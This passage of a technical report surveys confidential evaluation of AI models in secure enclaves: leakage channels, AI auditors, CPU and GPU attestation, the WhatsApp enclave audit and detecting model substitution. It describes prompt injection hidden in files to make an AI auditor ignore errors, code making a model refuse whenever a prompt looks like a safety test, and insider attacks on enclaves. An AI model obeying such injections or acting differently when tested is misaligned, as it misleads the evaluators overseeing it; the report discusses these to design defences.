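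The claim about leaks is weaker, because hidden code can send information out of the enclave through the results the protocol releases, without a network connection. The developer's inference code reads every question and determines every answer, so if the developer receives the score, the code can encode information in it using only permitted arithmetic. For example, if the code answers correctly only when a question concerns biology, the score roughly tells the developer how many biology questions the test contains. A score from 0 to 200 can carry at most $\log_2 201 \approx 7.7$ bits, which is far too little to transmit the questions, but a detailed report or a log file could carry much more. Thijsman and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their system, which controls the channels a program may use but not what it sends through them.

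An allow-list also can't show whether the code is honest. The developer could use only permitted arithmetic to make the model refuse whenever a prompt looks like a safety test, so the evaluator needs separate evidence that the same code serves the developer's customers. The evaluator's hidden code could mark good answers wrong. To guard against this, the two sides could first use that code to grade an open model whose ability both roughly know.

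Two other systems enforce limits on hidden code without showing any of it to the other party. Thijsman and colleagues put each party's program in its own sandbox, a compartment where it can reach other programs only through declared channels. Their software quarantines each submission, compares the access it requests with the plan, and discards it if the two differ. A small image classifier took 14% longer with the sandbox and the enclave than with neither, while a database ran at about half speed. The prototype runs on a CPU and does not verify who submits a file.

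In *Practical and Efficient in-Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance*, Liu, Wang and colleagues have the code's owner compile it with safety checks, for instance before every write to memory. A small public program in the enclave confirms that all the checks are present before it runs the code. The checks slow programs by about 20% on average. This method is stricter than an allow-list because it covers the finished machine code, but Liu and colleagues built it for SGX, an older kind of Intel enclave. A large model would need something similar for its GPU code.

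For now, the practical choice is to combine an allow-list, a sandbox with no network access, and a very small output. This makes it hard to steal the weights or the questions in bulk, but a few bits can still leak.

### An AI model as inspector

None of these tools can judge what a piece of code is for. A trusted person could, and *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage et al., 2025) proposes using a capable AI model instead. Inside an enclave, the model could read one side's secret files, answer the other side's questions about them, and lose its memory when the machine stops.

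In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) built a system in which the owner keeps its files on its own computers and sends them to an AI auditor in an enclave on request. The other party asks the auditor questions, such as whether the code implements the algorithm in a published paper. The auditor can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a fixed filter blocks anything else. Rowstron tested the system on the code of 21 computer science papers, checking five properties of each, and the auditor could tell the right code from wrong code submitted as a control.

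Each answer is one of four options and carries at most two bits, so a session of 40 questions can leak at most 80 bits. That is too few to reveal a 256-bit key, but four sessions could leak 320 bits, so the limit has to apply to the total across all sessions with the same questioner. The time the auditor takes to answer could leak more. Rowstron suggests making every answer take equally long, for example 20 minutes, but did not implement this. Forty questions would then take more than 13 hours.

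A more serious weakness is prompt injection, in which the owner's files contain a hidden instruction to the auditor, such as a comment telling it to ignore errors. Both sides will probably want an open-weight auditor that they can examine, but then the owner can practise on its own copy until the injection works. Rowstron accepts that the system can't prevent this. Instead, the owner and the auditor both sign a running hash of everything they exchange, so the owner can't later deny what it showed. However, only the owner can open the auditor's full report, and the owner has a reason to hide an injection. The other side would need a contract or a court order to see the report.

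The auditor must also be capable enough. Rowstron's system can run a small open model inside the enclave or send requests to a stronger model outside, whose provider then sees some of the files. Few developers would show their inference code to a competitor. A GPU enclave can hold a larger open model, which would reduce the need for the outside one.

An AI inspector makes sense as an extra check on code that has already passed the allow-list and will run in a sandbox. If the code's owner fools the inspector, the sandbox still limits what can leave it. The inspector's verdict should not be the only condition for releasing a key.

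### Joining attested steps

Many audits have several stages, and researchers have usually designed a new protocol for each kind of audit. *Cove*, a framework for audits with several parties, instead treats each attested computation as a reusable part and combines these parts into longer workflows.

Schnabl and colleagues' system uses such a chain. Their enclave was too small for the full model, so a first enclave program compresses the weights $M$ into a version $M_q$, which stores each weight less precisely, and signs a record containing the hashes of both. A second program tests $M_q$ and signs a record containing the hash of $M_q$, the hashes of the test and its code, and the result $R$. Anyone can check that the hash of $M_q$ is the same in both records and conclude that $R$ came from testing a compressed version of $M$.

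A valid chain doesn't show that $M$ itself would have scored $R$. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. The more precise version answered 58.9% correctly, but it ran on an ordinary GPU with a different context size. The parties have to decide in the plan whether a result for the compressed model is good enough.

*Cove* describes three uses of its components: capability-attested inference, which links a model's answers to evidence about its abilities; attested confidential benchmarks; and bilateral capability verification, in which each party checks the other. Its prototype, which runs on Intel TDX, demonstrates the confidential benchmark. Two rivals could build the bilateral version by combining two such benchmarks with a final step that releases both results.

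### Two rivals test each other's models

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have an unreleased model and a secret test of 200 questions on computer attacks. Each wants to know whether the other's model can answer at least 120 questions correctly. They rent a GPU machine from a cloud company that neither controls.

The two companies sign a plan that allows one attempt per question and two restarts, and gives both of them the results of both evaluations. Each company commits to four files: its weights, inference code, questions and grading code. They exchange mock versions of these files, build the enclave image separately, compare hashes, and check the enclave's attestation report and public key. They then review each other's redacted code, and release their keys only after both have approved the code.

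Alder's model takes Birch's test first. The plan gives each program these permissions:

| Program | May read | May pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Alder's inference code (partly hidden) | Alder's weights and one of Birch's questions at a time | An answer, to Birch's grading code |
| Birch's grading code (partly hidden) | Alder's answers and Birch's answer key | A whole number from 0 to 200, to the referee program |
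| Referee program (public) | That number and the threshold of 120 | "Reached" or "not reached", after both tests finish |

The machine resets Alder's inference code after every question, so the code can't combine information from different questions. Alder's code could still try to signal information about the questions by reaching or missing the threshold, but this gives Alder only one bit, and faking the result would misstate its model's ability. Birch's grading code never has access to Alder's weights. The machine then clears its memory of both companies' programs, and Birch's model takes Alder's test under the same rules.

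The referee program holds the first result until the second is ready. Otherwise, Birch could learn about Alder's model and withdraw before its own was tested. But the program can't guarantee that both companies receive the results, because the cloud company controls the network and whoever launched the machine can switch it off.

### Aborts and fair release

According to Thijsman and colleagues, a crash does not expose the secrets, because they exist only in memory that disappears with the machine. Their system can't resume an interrupted test, so the parties have to restart it on a new machine.

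Aborting the protocol can leak information. Hidden code can be written to crash on a certain kind of question, which sends its owner one bit per attempt. A party that sees the result first can also abort to suppress it. In *Fairness in an Unfair World*, Choudhuri, Green and colleagues give the example of a bidder who learns first that she has lost an auction, claims a network failure, and returns with a slightly higher bid. A developer could do the same with a failed safety test. If a model passes 30% of the time because its answers vary between runs, a developer who can hide failures has a 66% chance of getting a pass within three attempts.

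The simplest defence is to record every launch in a public log before either side releases a key, so that an abandoned test remains visible. The plan can then specify that a test counts as incomplete once the allowed restarts run out. In a friendly audit, these measures and a contract are probably enough.

Rivals may want a guarantee that either both receive the result or neither does, which cryptographers call fairness. Richard Cleve proved that two parties exchanging messages can't achieve fairness for every kind of computation if one of them may cheat. Pass, Shi and Tramèr show in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* that the same limit holds if the enclaves lack trustworthy clocks, or if there is only one enclave, even with a clock. If each side has an enclave with a trustworthy clock, the two sides can come close to fairness.

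In Pass and colleagues' method, both enclaves hold the result but are programmed to reveal it only after a long delay. They then exchange acknowledgements, and each halves its delay whenever it receives one. If the delay starts at $2^{20}$ seconds, or about 12 days, it is down to one second once an enclave has received 20 acknowledgements. If Birch cuts the connection when its enclave's delay is down to 17 minutes, Alder's enclave will reveal the result after 34 minutes at most. Alder and Birch wouldn't need two large machines for this, because the GPU machine could send the encrypted results to a small enclave at each company, and these two would run this exchange.

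Choudhuri and colleagues avoid both the clocks and the delay by using a public log whose entries nobody can erase. Each side again has its own enclave and first receives the result in encrypted form. Each side also chooses a secret random token, and they exchange tokens once both hold the encrypted result. The enclaves decrypt the result only when they receive proof that both tokens are on the log. If Birch takes Alder's token and withholds its own, it still has to publish both to read the result, and Alder can then copy them from the log.

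Both companies must be able to read the log, and neither should control it. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest Google's public log of website certificates, but this would be a poor choice if Google's model were under test, because Google runs the log. Blockchains are another option, but *How to Design Fair Protocols in the Multi-Blockchain Setting* (Gaddam, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2023) notes that some blockchains restrict who may read or write entries. The two sides should therefore name the log in the plan and post a trial entry before they release any keys.

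## Checking the attestation before releasing weights or tests

In the example of the two rivals, Alder and Birch release their keys only after each has accepted the enclave's attestation report. Neither company can take a key back, so a mistake in this check can expose the weights or the questions even if the rest of the protocol is sound. The check follows a chain from a secret inside the processor to the public key that protects what the company sends. The GPU has its own chain, which must also be checked.

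### The processor's chain

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes the attestation chain on the AMD processors that Meta uses to run AI models on users' private messages inside enclaves. Both this chain and Intel's lead from a secret in the chip to a certificate from the vendor, though the details differ.

AMD places a secret in each chip's security processor, which combines it with the version numbers of the chip's firmware (the low-level software that runs the hardware) to derive the private signing key. AMD signs the certificate for the matching public key with an intermediate key, and signs the intermediate key's certificate with its root key. The verifier keeps its own copy of the root certificate, so the host can't substitute a false one.

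A firmware update changes the signing key, because the key is derived partly from the firmware's version numbers. Firmware can derive the keys of older versions but not of newer ones. Suppose version 5 fixes a security flaw. An attacker who controls version 4 can write "version 5" in a report, but can sign it only with a key whose certificate states version 4 or lower. The verifier therefore has to compare the version in the report with the version in the certificate.

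In a measured boot, the security processor hashes the virtual machine's firmware, operating system kernel, start-up settings and a small start-up file system to produce the launch measurement. The start-up file system contains the expected hash of the main file system, which in turn contains a list of expected hashes for the application packages. If someone changes a line of the evaluation program, its package no longer matches the list. If they also change the list, the hash of the main file system changes, and so does the launch measurement. This single measurement can therefore cover the whole guest image and the application, provided each layer checks the next.

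The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. A program inside the enclave creates a new key pair and requests a report that covers the public key, the nonce and the hashes of any files loaded separately. If the report didn't cover the public key, the host could send its own public key with a genuine report and then read everything the verifier sent.

### Reading a report

A simplified report for Birch, with invented values, might look like this:

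| Field | Value | What Birch checks |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 51d8… | The chip's certificate validates it, the certificates lead to AMD's root, and AMD has revoked none of them |
| Firmware version | 5 | It matches the chip's certificate and meets the agreed minimum |
| Launch measurement | 7c41… | It equals the reference value that Birch computed from the agreed source code |
| Security settings | Debugging off, migration off | They match the plan |
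| Report data | e09b… | It equals the hash that Birch computes from the enclave's public key, its own nonce and the agreed file hashes |
| Chip identifier | A17… | The chip's certificate contains the same identifier, and the plan lists it |

Birch should check the signature first, because without a valid signature anyone could have invented the other fields. The settings need a separate check because a host could start the right software in a debugging mode that lets the host inspect the enclave's memory. If everything matches, Birch encrypts its decryption key so that only the holder of the enclave's private key can read it. If anything doesn't match, Birch's software should stop rather than display a warning that a hurried employee can dismiss.

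### The GPU's chain

The processor's report does not cover the GPU, so software inside the confidential virtual machine has to check the GPU. Birch can confirm that this software is present because the launch measurement covers it.

NVIDIA has published little about how its side works. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of it by adding monitoring code to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting calls to an encryption library and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. They tested one H100 GPU in a server with AMD processors.

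Several security processors inside the GPU share the work. The Foundation Security Processor checks NVIDIA's signatures on the firmware for the GPU System Processor and starts it. The GPU System Processor manages the GPU and negotiates encryption keys with the driver. The Secure Processor, or SEC2, verifies signed commands and erases memory. Copy engines encrypt or decrypt data as they move it. In its patents, NVIDIA assigns attestation to SEC2, but in a talk it assigned attestation to the Foundation Security Processor. Gu and colleagues consider the difference unimportant for security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary.

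NVIDIA burns a device identity key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from its secret and hashes of its firmware, then certifies that key with the device identity key. The GPU supplies the certificates for these two keys, and the driver supplies three more that lead to NVIDIA's root. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has compromised the driver, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. It then requests the attestation report, which contains 64 records with hashes of firmware and settings, and compares these records with NVIDIA's signed reference files.

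Birch can itself compute the virtual machine's reference value, but it has to take the GPU's from NVIDIA. A match shows that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA has approved. Nobody outside NVIDIA can rebuild that firmware, because its source is closed. The main libraries of CUDA, NVIDIA's system for running programs on its GPUs, are also closed, but the kernel driver, the shared-memory driver, and some of the attestation tools are open source.

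The driver and the GPU System Processor also set up an encrypted session. They agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it, including 32 for the copy engines, with different keys for each direction. A counter changes with every message, so the host can't replay an old one.

Confidential mode also blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers, small storage locations that configure the chip. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in the register space that the host can address. In normal mode, 7.94% returned a usable value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 positions) in confidential mode. NVIDIA has not documented what all 1,042 do, and the researchers ask it to explain why they remain accessible.

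### What the host can see between processor and GPU

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory. The sender therefore encrypts or signs data and places it in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read, and the receiver collects it from there. Gu and colleagues identified six data paths that need protection:

| Data path | What NVIDIA protects | What remains exposed |
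|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Encrypts the contents | Message headers and queue positions |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Encrypts the data | Timing that can reveal the size of a transfer |
| Memory fault reports | Encrypts the details | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs |
| Unified memory, which shares addresses between CPU and GPU | Encrypts most commands and completion signals | Queue positions and completion signals in the channel that sets up the others |
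| Memory erasure | Signs the commands | The commands themselves and the completion signals |
| CUDA operations | Unknown, because the software is closed | Unknown |

The exposed queue positions are the most serious finding. A host that changes them may be able to reorder, repeat or skip commands without decrypting any. The table of their locations begins with its own memory address, so the host can find them easily by searching for a page whose first number equals the page's address. In the unified-memory path, a host could try to redirect the GPU to commands of its own, but SEC2 should reject them because they lack a valid signature.

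The timing finding is weaker. Across 4,394 transfers, those of 8 to 256 bytes took similar times, while those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. Timing therefore reveals something about the activity, but not the data.

Ending an evaluation with a GPU reset, which deletes the session keys and wipes the memory, is safer than relying on SEC2's signal that it has finished erasing memory. SEC2 can't encrypt that signal, so a host could tamper with it, and the driver might then treat the memory as clean too early.

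Gu and colleagues did not recover any weights or prompts through these gaps. But in an evaluation, the weights and prompts travel to the GPU through CUDA, the one path the researchers couldn't inspect properly. They saw its software fetch suitable encryption keys, but they call their account of what it encrypts "reasoned speculation". A developer with very valuable weights could ask NVIDIA for an independent review of this software. The results also apply only to a single GPU, and on the H100 generation, links between GPUs are unencrypted.

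### Connecting a hash to source code

A launch measurement identifies a file but doesn't reveal what the file does. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Meta's system by the security company Trail of Bits, gives an example. An engineer alters the program that starts the virtual machine so that it compares only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash, and slips the change into a legitimate update, when everyone expects the measurement to change anyway. Someone can then try about 4.3 billion variants of a malicious start-up file until the first 4 bytes of the hash match. The machine passes every ordinary test, and its measurement equals the published reference value.

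Reproducible builds prevent file substitution, because anyone can compile the reviewed source and compare the hashes. Trask and colleagues point out that one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substituted file. They also acknowledge that nobody can rebuild the processor's closed firmware. The verifier has to trust the chip vendor for the firmware, but can still insist on a minimum firmware version.

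Producing an identical file every time is hard. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) lists time stamps, file order, folder names and leftover memory among the things that can change the output. The Debian project, which maintains a large Linux distribution, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. In its 2023 release, 2.0% of packages were still not reproducible. An evaluation image can be much smaller, but it may include third-party software that the parties can't rebuild. They can at least record the hash of each such file.

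The easier alternative, compiling the source once inside an enclave, is called an attestable build. It has four steps:

1. The enclave starts from a public image with a known measurement.
2. It downloads the source code and build instructions, and a protected program records their hash.
3. It compiles the code in a sandbox, so that a malicious build script can't alter the recorded hash.
4. The protected program adds the hash of the finished file, and the hardware signs both hashes together with the measurement of the build image.

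Anyone who receives the file can compare its hash with the signed record and see which source code it came from. Hugenroth and colleagues built large projects this way, including the Clang compiler, without changing the projects' source code. Their prototype, which uses Amazon's Nitro enclaves, took 42 seconds longer to start and made builds about 14% slower, or up to 68% slower with a stronger sandbox.

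The method also works for secret source code, because the build record contains only a hash of the code. An auditor whom both sides trust could read Alder's inference code and sign its hash. Birch could then use the build record to check that the file in the enclave came from the code the auditor had read. Birch couldn't check this directly with a reproducible build, because it would need the source to repeat the build.

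However, an attestable build depends on the chip vendor and on the compiler in the build image. If the evaluation already relies on the same vendor, this adds little new risk. Parties that disagree about vendors can combine attestable and reproducible builds by running a reproducible build in enclaves from, say, Intel, AMD and Arm. If all three produce the same file, the file can be trusted as long as at least one of the enclaves is uncompromised. The initial build image should also be reproducible, because otherwise the parties would have to trust an unknown image.

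### Who may act as verifier

Ideally, each party should verify the report itself, with software it wrote or chose. Trask and colleagues designed their protocol this way so that nobody has to accept another participant's verdict or depend on a central service. A small evaluator that can't rebuild the image can hire an auditor to compute the reference value, then run the remaining checks itself with standard tools. It can also delegate the whole check, but then whoever performs it can approve a machine that should fail.

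A cloud company's verification service is convenient and may be good enough for a friendly audit, but it is a poor choice when the company also owns the model, as Google did in the Gemini pilot. The software that checks the GPU can reasonably run inside the enclave, since the parties have agreed on its code.

WhatsApp had to solve this for users who can't inspect software themselves. The verifier is the app on the user's phone, which Meta writes. Meta therefore submits the hash of each approved image to a log at Cloudflare, a separate company, and the app rejects images without Cloudflare's signature. Outside researchers can look for suspicious entries in the log. Hess and colleagues note that Meta and Cloudflare could together rewrite the log's history, because its entries are not cryptographically linked. Alder and Birch can avoid this risk by comparing their reference values directly.

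### What a valid report shows

If the verifier has made all the checks and nobody has stolen or misused a signing key, a valid report shows that:

- a chip certified by the vendor produced the report;
- the chip runs firmware of at least the required version;
- the measured software matches the reference value;
- the security settings in the report were active;
- the report is new and belongs to the public key that the verifier received.

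It does not show that:

- **The software is correct.** A program with a bug that prints test questions into a log produces a perfectly valid report.
- **The measurement covered the configuration.** The host supplies settings, hardware descriptions and other files, any of which can change what the software does.
- **Nothing changed after launch.** Hugenroth and colleagues stress that the guarantees of current virtual-machine enclaves stop at boot. A program that later downloads and runs new code keeps its original measurement.
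- **No second enclave runs beside it.** Comparing public keys exposes a second copy of the agreed image, but the host can also run an unrelated virtual machine that shares the processor and watches for leaks. The parties have to rule out such neighbours through the machine's settings or by reserving the whole server.
- **The machine is in a particular place.** A chip produces the same kind of report in a guarded data centre and in an attacker's laboratory. Someone has to record the chip's identifier where the machine stands and add it to the plan.

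### What the WhatsApp audit found

WhatsApp's system resembles an evaluation in which the developer is also the host. Meta owns the machines and writes the software, yet promises that its own engineers can't read the messages. In February 2025, before launch, Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks examining the system with full access to the source code. Its consultants reported 28 problems, eight of them of high severity:

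| Gap | What an insider could do | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement left out a settings file | Make the enclave load hostile code | Accept only fixed settings with harmless characters |
| The measurement left out hardware tables | Describe a false device that reads and writes protected memory | Check the tables against a hash covered by the measurement |
| Reports contained no nonce from the user's phone | Steal a session key once and impersonate the enclave from then on | Include a nonce in each report |
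| The app trusted the firmware version in the report | Control old firmware and claim that it is current | Compare the version with AMD's certificate |
| The app accepted any genuine AMD chip | Use a chip or stolen key from elsewhere | Log the identities of approved chips (partial fix) |
| Outsiders couldn't reproduce the image | Hide a change in compiled software | Track the source of each build (partial fix) |
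| The app didn't check which log an entry came from | Register a hostile image in an unmonitored test log | Accept only named logs |
| Nobody checked the GPU's report | Insert a device that poses as a protected GPU and records data | Check the GPU before the service starts |

An insider could use the settings file to run hostile software behind a valid report. The file was on a disk that the host gave the virtual machine at start-up, and the launch measurement did not cover the disk's files. It set environment variables, which are named values that programs read when they start. An insider could add a variable that makes Linux load extra code before the main program, and put that code on the same disk, disguised as an expected data file. The code would run with full privileges and could copy users' messages without changing the measurement.

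Hardware tables tell an operating system which devices the machine has, and they can contain small programs. The consultants wrote a table for a device that didn't exist. During start-up, the operating system ran the table's program, which wrote a number the consultants had chosen to a location in the virtual machine's memory. The launch measurement did not change.

Several gaps were worse in combination. A Meta engineer could buy an ordinary server with an AMD processor, run the genuine WhatsApp image on it, and attack the hardware in private to extract a session key. Back at Meta, the engineer could use the stolen key and its report to intercept messages, because the app checked neither the report's age nor the chip's identity. In an evaluation, Alder could attack a copy of the agreed image in the same way, then use the stolen key and its report to collect Birch's questions.

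Two less severe findings also matter for model evaluations. The service loaded weights from "pickle" files, a Python format that can contain executable code, so code hidden in a weights file could take control of the enclave. An evaluator should require a format that can't contain code, such as safetensors. The consultants also altered a file so that its hash no longer matched the log, and the main service started even though the checking program reported an error.

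Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems before launch, partly fixed four, and explained why it left the other eight, which were of low or informational severity. The partial fix for chip identity records which chips Meta uses, but outsiders still can't confirm that nobody has tampered with them. Meta initially checked GPUs against reference values stored in the image and postponed revocation checks. An enclave without network access can receive signed revocation answers through the host, but the verifier should supply the current time so that the host can't reuse an old answer.

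Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) attributes the problems to implementation and deployment rather than to fundamental flaws in enclaves. That is fair for the missing nonce and the unmeasured files, which ordinary engineering could fix, but less convincing for the location of the chips, because better code can't make an AMD report show where the machine is. The audit found eight serious gaps that Meta's engineers had missed, which suggests that a small evaluator shouldn't design its own enclave image if it can use one that specialists have already examined.

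Trail of Bits recommends negative testing, in which testers supply bad inputs and confirm that the system rejects them. Alder and Birch can do this with dummy weights and harmless questions before the real run. They should change one byte of the evaluation program, replay an old report, claim a newer firmware version, add an unexpected setting, and attach a GPU with confidential mode switched off. If either company's software releases its dummy key in any of these cases, they should fix the check before loading anything secret.

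## Showing that the tested model is the model in use

If all these checks succeed and the enclave reports that Alder's model did not reach the threshold of 120 correct answers, Birch can be confident that this result came from the weights Alder loaded. But Alder could have loaded a weaker version, such as a copy from halfway through training, or could give its customers a different model. The attestation report can't rule out either, because it covers only what is inside one enclave.

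Buyers of AI services already face a similar problem. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) checked 28 offers of well-known models on six resale platforms and found that seven gave significantly different answers from the originals. This doesn't prove deliberate substitution, but resellers have a motive, since a cheaper model saves them money. A developer facing a safety test has a different motive for substitution, to make its model look less dangerous.

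### Committing to the weights

For a large model, Alder can commit to the weights with a hash tree, which is faster to compute and more useful than a single hash of the whole file. Alder cuts the weights into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash remains. This last hash, the root, is the commitment. The table shows a tree for a model with four blocks, A to D, using invented two-character hashes. Real hashes usually have 64 characters.

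| Level | Original model | After a change to one weight in C |
|---|---|---|
| Block hashes | 3f, a1, 7c, 09 | 3f, a1, **d6**, 09 |
| Pair hashes | b4, 52 | b4, **1b** |
| Root | e8 | **90** |

The tree also lets Alder prove that block C belongs to the model without showing the other blocks. Alder gives an auditor C and the hashes 09 and b4. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with 09 and then with b4, and checks that the outcome is e8. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each would have 140,000 one-megabyte blocks, but a proof for one block would need only 18 hashes.

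A GPU can hash many blocks at once. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that splits each array of weights into fixed-size pieces and hashes them in parallel. *Sentry* (2025) describes one that builds a hash tree for each layer and combines the layer hashes into a single hash for the whole model. Alder should publish only the hash for the whole model, because the layer hashes would reveal how many layers the model has and which ones change between versions.

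### What the commitment must cover

Gloria Z warns that a careless hashing scheme can give two very different models the same hash, even if the hash function is sound. For example, the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 can fill a two-by-two grid of weights row by row or column by column. Given the input (0, 1), the first grid produces (2, 4) and the second (3, 4). If the scheme hashes only the list of numbers, both grids have the same hash. A similar problem arises if the program hashes the weights before rounding them to save memory, because the commitment then describes numbers the model no longer uses.

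The remedy is to define one exact encoding before hashing. *H-CRSPV* (2026) specifies the number format, byte order, order of the values, length and division into blocks, and requires the software to reject any file that deviates.

Even a perfect hash of the weights leaves out much of what determines a model's behaviour:

| Component | What Alder could do if the commitment omits it |
|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Test a heavily rounded version and deploy the full one |
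| Adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a finished model) | Add a skill or remove refusals after the test |
| Tokenizer (the program that turns text into tokens) | Garble certain words so that the model fails on them |
| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Tell the model to decline questions about computer attacks during the test |
| Inference code and sampling settings | Cut answers short or make them more random |
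| Safety filters | Test with strict filters and deploy with weak ones |
| Tools, such as web search or code execution | Withhold them in the test and supply them to customers |

Alder can hash each component separately and then hash the list of results. If Alder later changes the system prompt, Birch can see that this component changed and the weights did not. Separate hashes also let the two sides compare the remaining components with the deployed version when the evaluator deliberately tests a model without its filters. A system prompt may be short enough to guess, so Alder should add a random number to it before hashing it, as the evaluator does with its questions. Some tools, such as a search engine that changes daily, have no fixed file to hash, so the two sides can only name them in the plan and record what they return during the test.

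### Attested inference and a public registry

The most reliable way to link the test to deployment is to run the deployed model in enclaves too. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the customer-facing enclave first fetches the signed test records from a public log. It then loads the weights, hashes them, and stops if the hash differs from the recorded one. Each answer comes with a signed record that connects the model, the prompt, the answer and the test result. *Cove*'s capability-attested inference serves the same purpose.

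Running a model in an enclave slows it modestly on a single GPU. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran Llama-3-8B on an H100 handling 64 requests at once and measured 943 tokens per second in an enclave and 971 without one, a loss of 3%. With one request at a time, the loss was 15%. The larger burden is organisational, since the developer has to move its whole service into enclaves and let outsiders check them.

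Attested inference covers only the requests that the enclave handles. Alder could serve the tested model to customers who ask for a signed record and another model to everyone else. Customers' software should therefore reject answers that lack a valid record. Birch can also buy access under another name to check whether ordinary customers receive valid records.

A public registry lists every test with its model commitment, the hash of the test, the date and the signed result. It costs almost nothing to run. By itself it cannot detect any model substitution, because it doesn't record which model answers customers. If inference is also attested, any customer can look up the tests for the model they are using. The registry also reveals how often a company tests and perhaps when a release is near, so two rivals may prefer a log that only they can read.

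### Re-running sampled answers

If Alder won't run its whole service in enclaves, it can let Birch check a sample of past answers. Repeating the computation and comparing the text doesn't work, because the text can differ even when the developer is honest. Computers round after every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different results. These differences can change one token, which can alter the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model gave 80 different answers to one prompt in 1,000 runs, even though it always chose the most probable token.

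Their own method tolerates these small differences. A model normally chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. The developer discloses the seed, and the verifier runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model. At each position, the verifier uses the same random numbers to work out which token the trusted copy would have chosen, and measures how far below it the developer's token scored. When the developer ran the declared model, more than 98% of tokens matched. When the model was secretly quantised to 4 bits, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, about 300 tokens were enough to detect the change almost every time. Subtler changes took thousands of tokens to detect, and the smallest were hard to detect in one model when the developer and verifier used different GPUs.

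The verifier needs the weights, so the developer and evaluator would have to run this check in an enclave that holds the committed model. The check takes less compute than generating the answers did, because a GPU typically processes finished text three to five times as fast as it generates new text. They can also check just a small random sample of the answers. If 1% of answers come from another model, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them, though each answer has to be long enough to judge separately.

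The method fails if Alder chooses which answers Birch checks, because Alder will choose ones that the tested model produced. Alder should therefore commit to a log of all its answers before Birch draws the sample, and Birch should check that the log includes requests it sent anonymously. Even then, the method misses answers to other users that Alder never logs. Outsiders without the random seeds can check only answers for which the model always takes the most likely token, and a provider could use the tested model for those requests alone.

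### Comparing test and production answers

Statistical comparison needs less cooperation from the developer. Fang and colleagues' method uses obscure factual questions that a model answers the same way each time, correctly or not. For example, GPT-5.4 reliably answers 126 °C when asked for the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. Other models often give different answers, so a few hundred such questions work as a fingerprint.

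The researchers had each of 16 models propose questions and kept those it answered the same way under different settings. They then asked each model its remaining questions again to measure how often its answers changed. For GPT-5.4, 317 questions remained and 1.6% of the answers changed. The method allows for a true rate of up to about 4%, so it would raise an alarm at roughly 20 mismatches. When GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model, answered the questions made for the flagship models, 72% to 79% of its answers did not match.

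| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace a model with one in the same or a lower price class | 155 of 155 detected |
| Compare a model with itself | 0 of 16 false alarms |
| Replace a model with one in a higher price class | 72 of 85 detected |
| Use a quantised version or another provider's copy of the same model | 0 of 9 detected |

An audit costs at most $0.67 in API fees, the price for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, plus at most a few dollars to prepare the questions. Birch could have the committed model generate and answer audit questions inside the enclave, then ask Alder's public service the same questions. The plan would have to allow these questions and answers to leave the enclave.

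Fang and colleagues leave upgrades out of their main score because a reseller has little reason to supply a better model than the customer paid for. In a test for dangerous abilities, however, upgrades are the main concern, because Alder gains by submitting a weak model and deploying a strong one. The method missed 13 upgrades, all involving weaker models with few usable questions, but it easily detected the same pairs when the weaker model replaced the stronger one. Birch should therefore also make questions from the deployed model and put them to the tested model in the enclave.

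A provider can also cheat by sending only some requests to a substitute model. With two rounds of questions, the method detected such mixtures 95% of the time only once the substitute's share of requests reached a threshold, which ranged from 15% to 55%. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) can detect smaller shares by measuring how unlikely the claimed model was to produce each answer, which again requires the model's weights. When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute, it detected the mixture at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Its false alarm rate stayed below 7% for all 26 honest providers. But it almost never detected the substitute in long answers when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform.

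A developer that recognises the test questions can defeat any of these comparisons by sending those questions to the tested model. Fresh questions that look like ordinary requests are harder to recognise. Statistical comparison works well for catching a crude swap, but a match is weak evidence that the model in use is the tested one and not a closely related version.

### When an update needs a new test

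Developers often change their models, sometimes without saying so. When Fang and colleagues retested 11 models after about six months, GLM-5's rate of mismatches with its own earlier answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. Every change to a committed component produces a new root, but repeating the whole evaluation each time would be wasteful, so the plan should state in advance which changes require which tests.

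Converting a model's weights to a different file format needs no new test if an attested program confirms that their values are unchanged. A quantised version needs at least a partial retest, because the effect of quantisation varies. In Cai and colleagues' measurements, an 8-bit version of Llama-3-70B scored 77.8% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, compared with 78.2% for the original. For the smaller Llama-3-8B, 8-bit quantisation lowered the score on a mathematics test from 20.4% to 15.2%. The parties could rerun a random part of the evaluation on the quantised version and repeat all of it if the results differ from the original's by more than an agreed margin.

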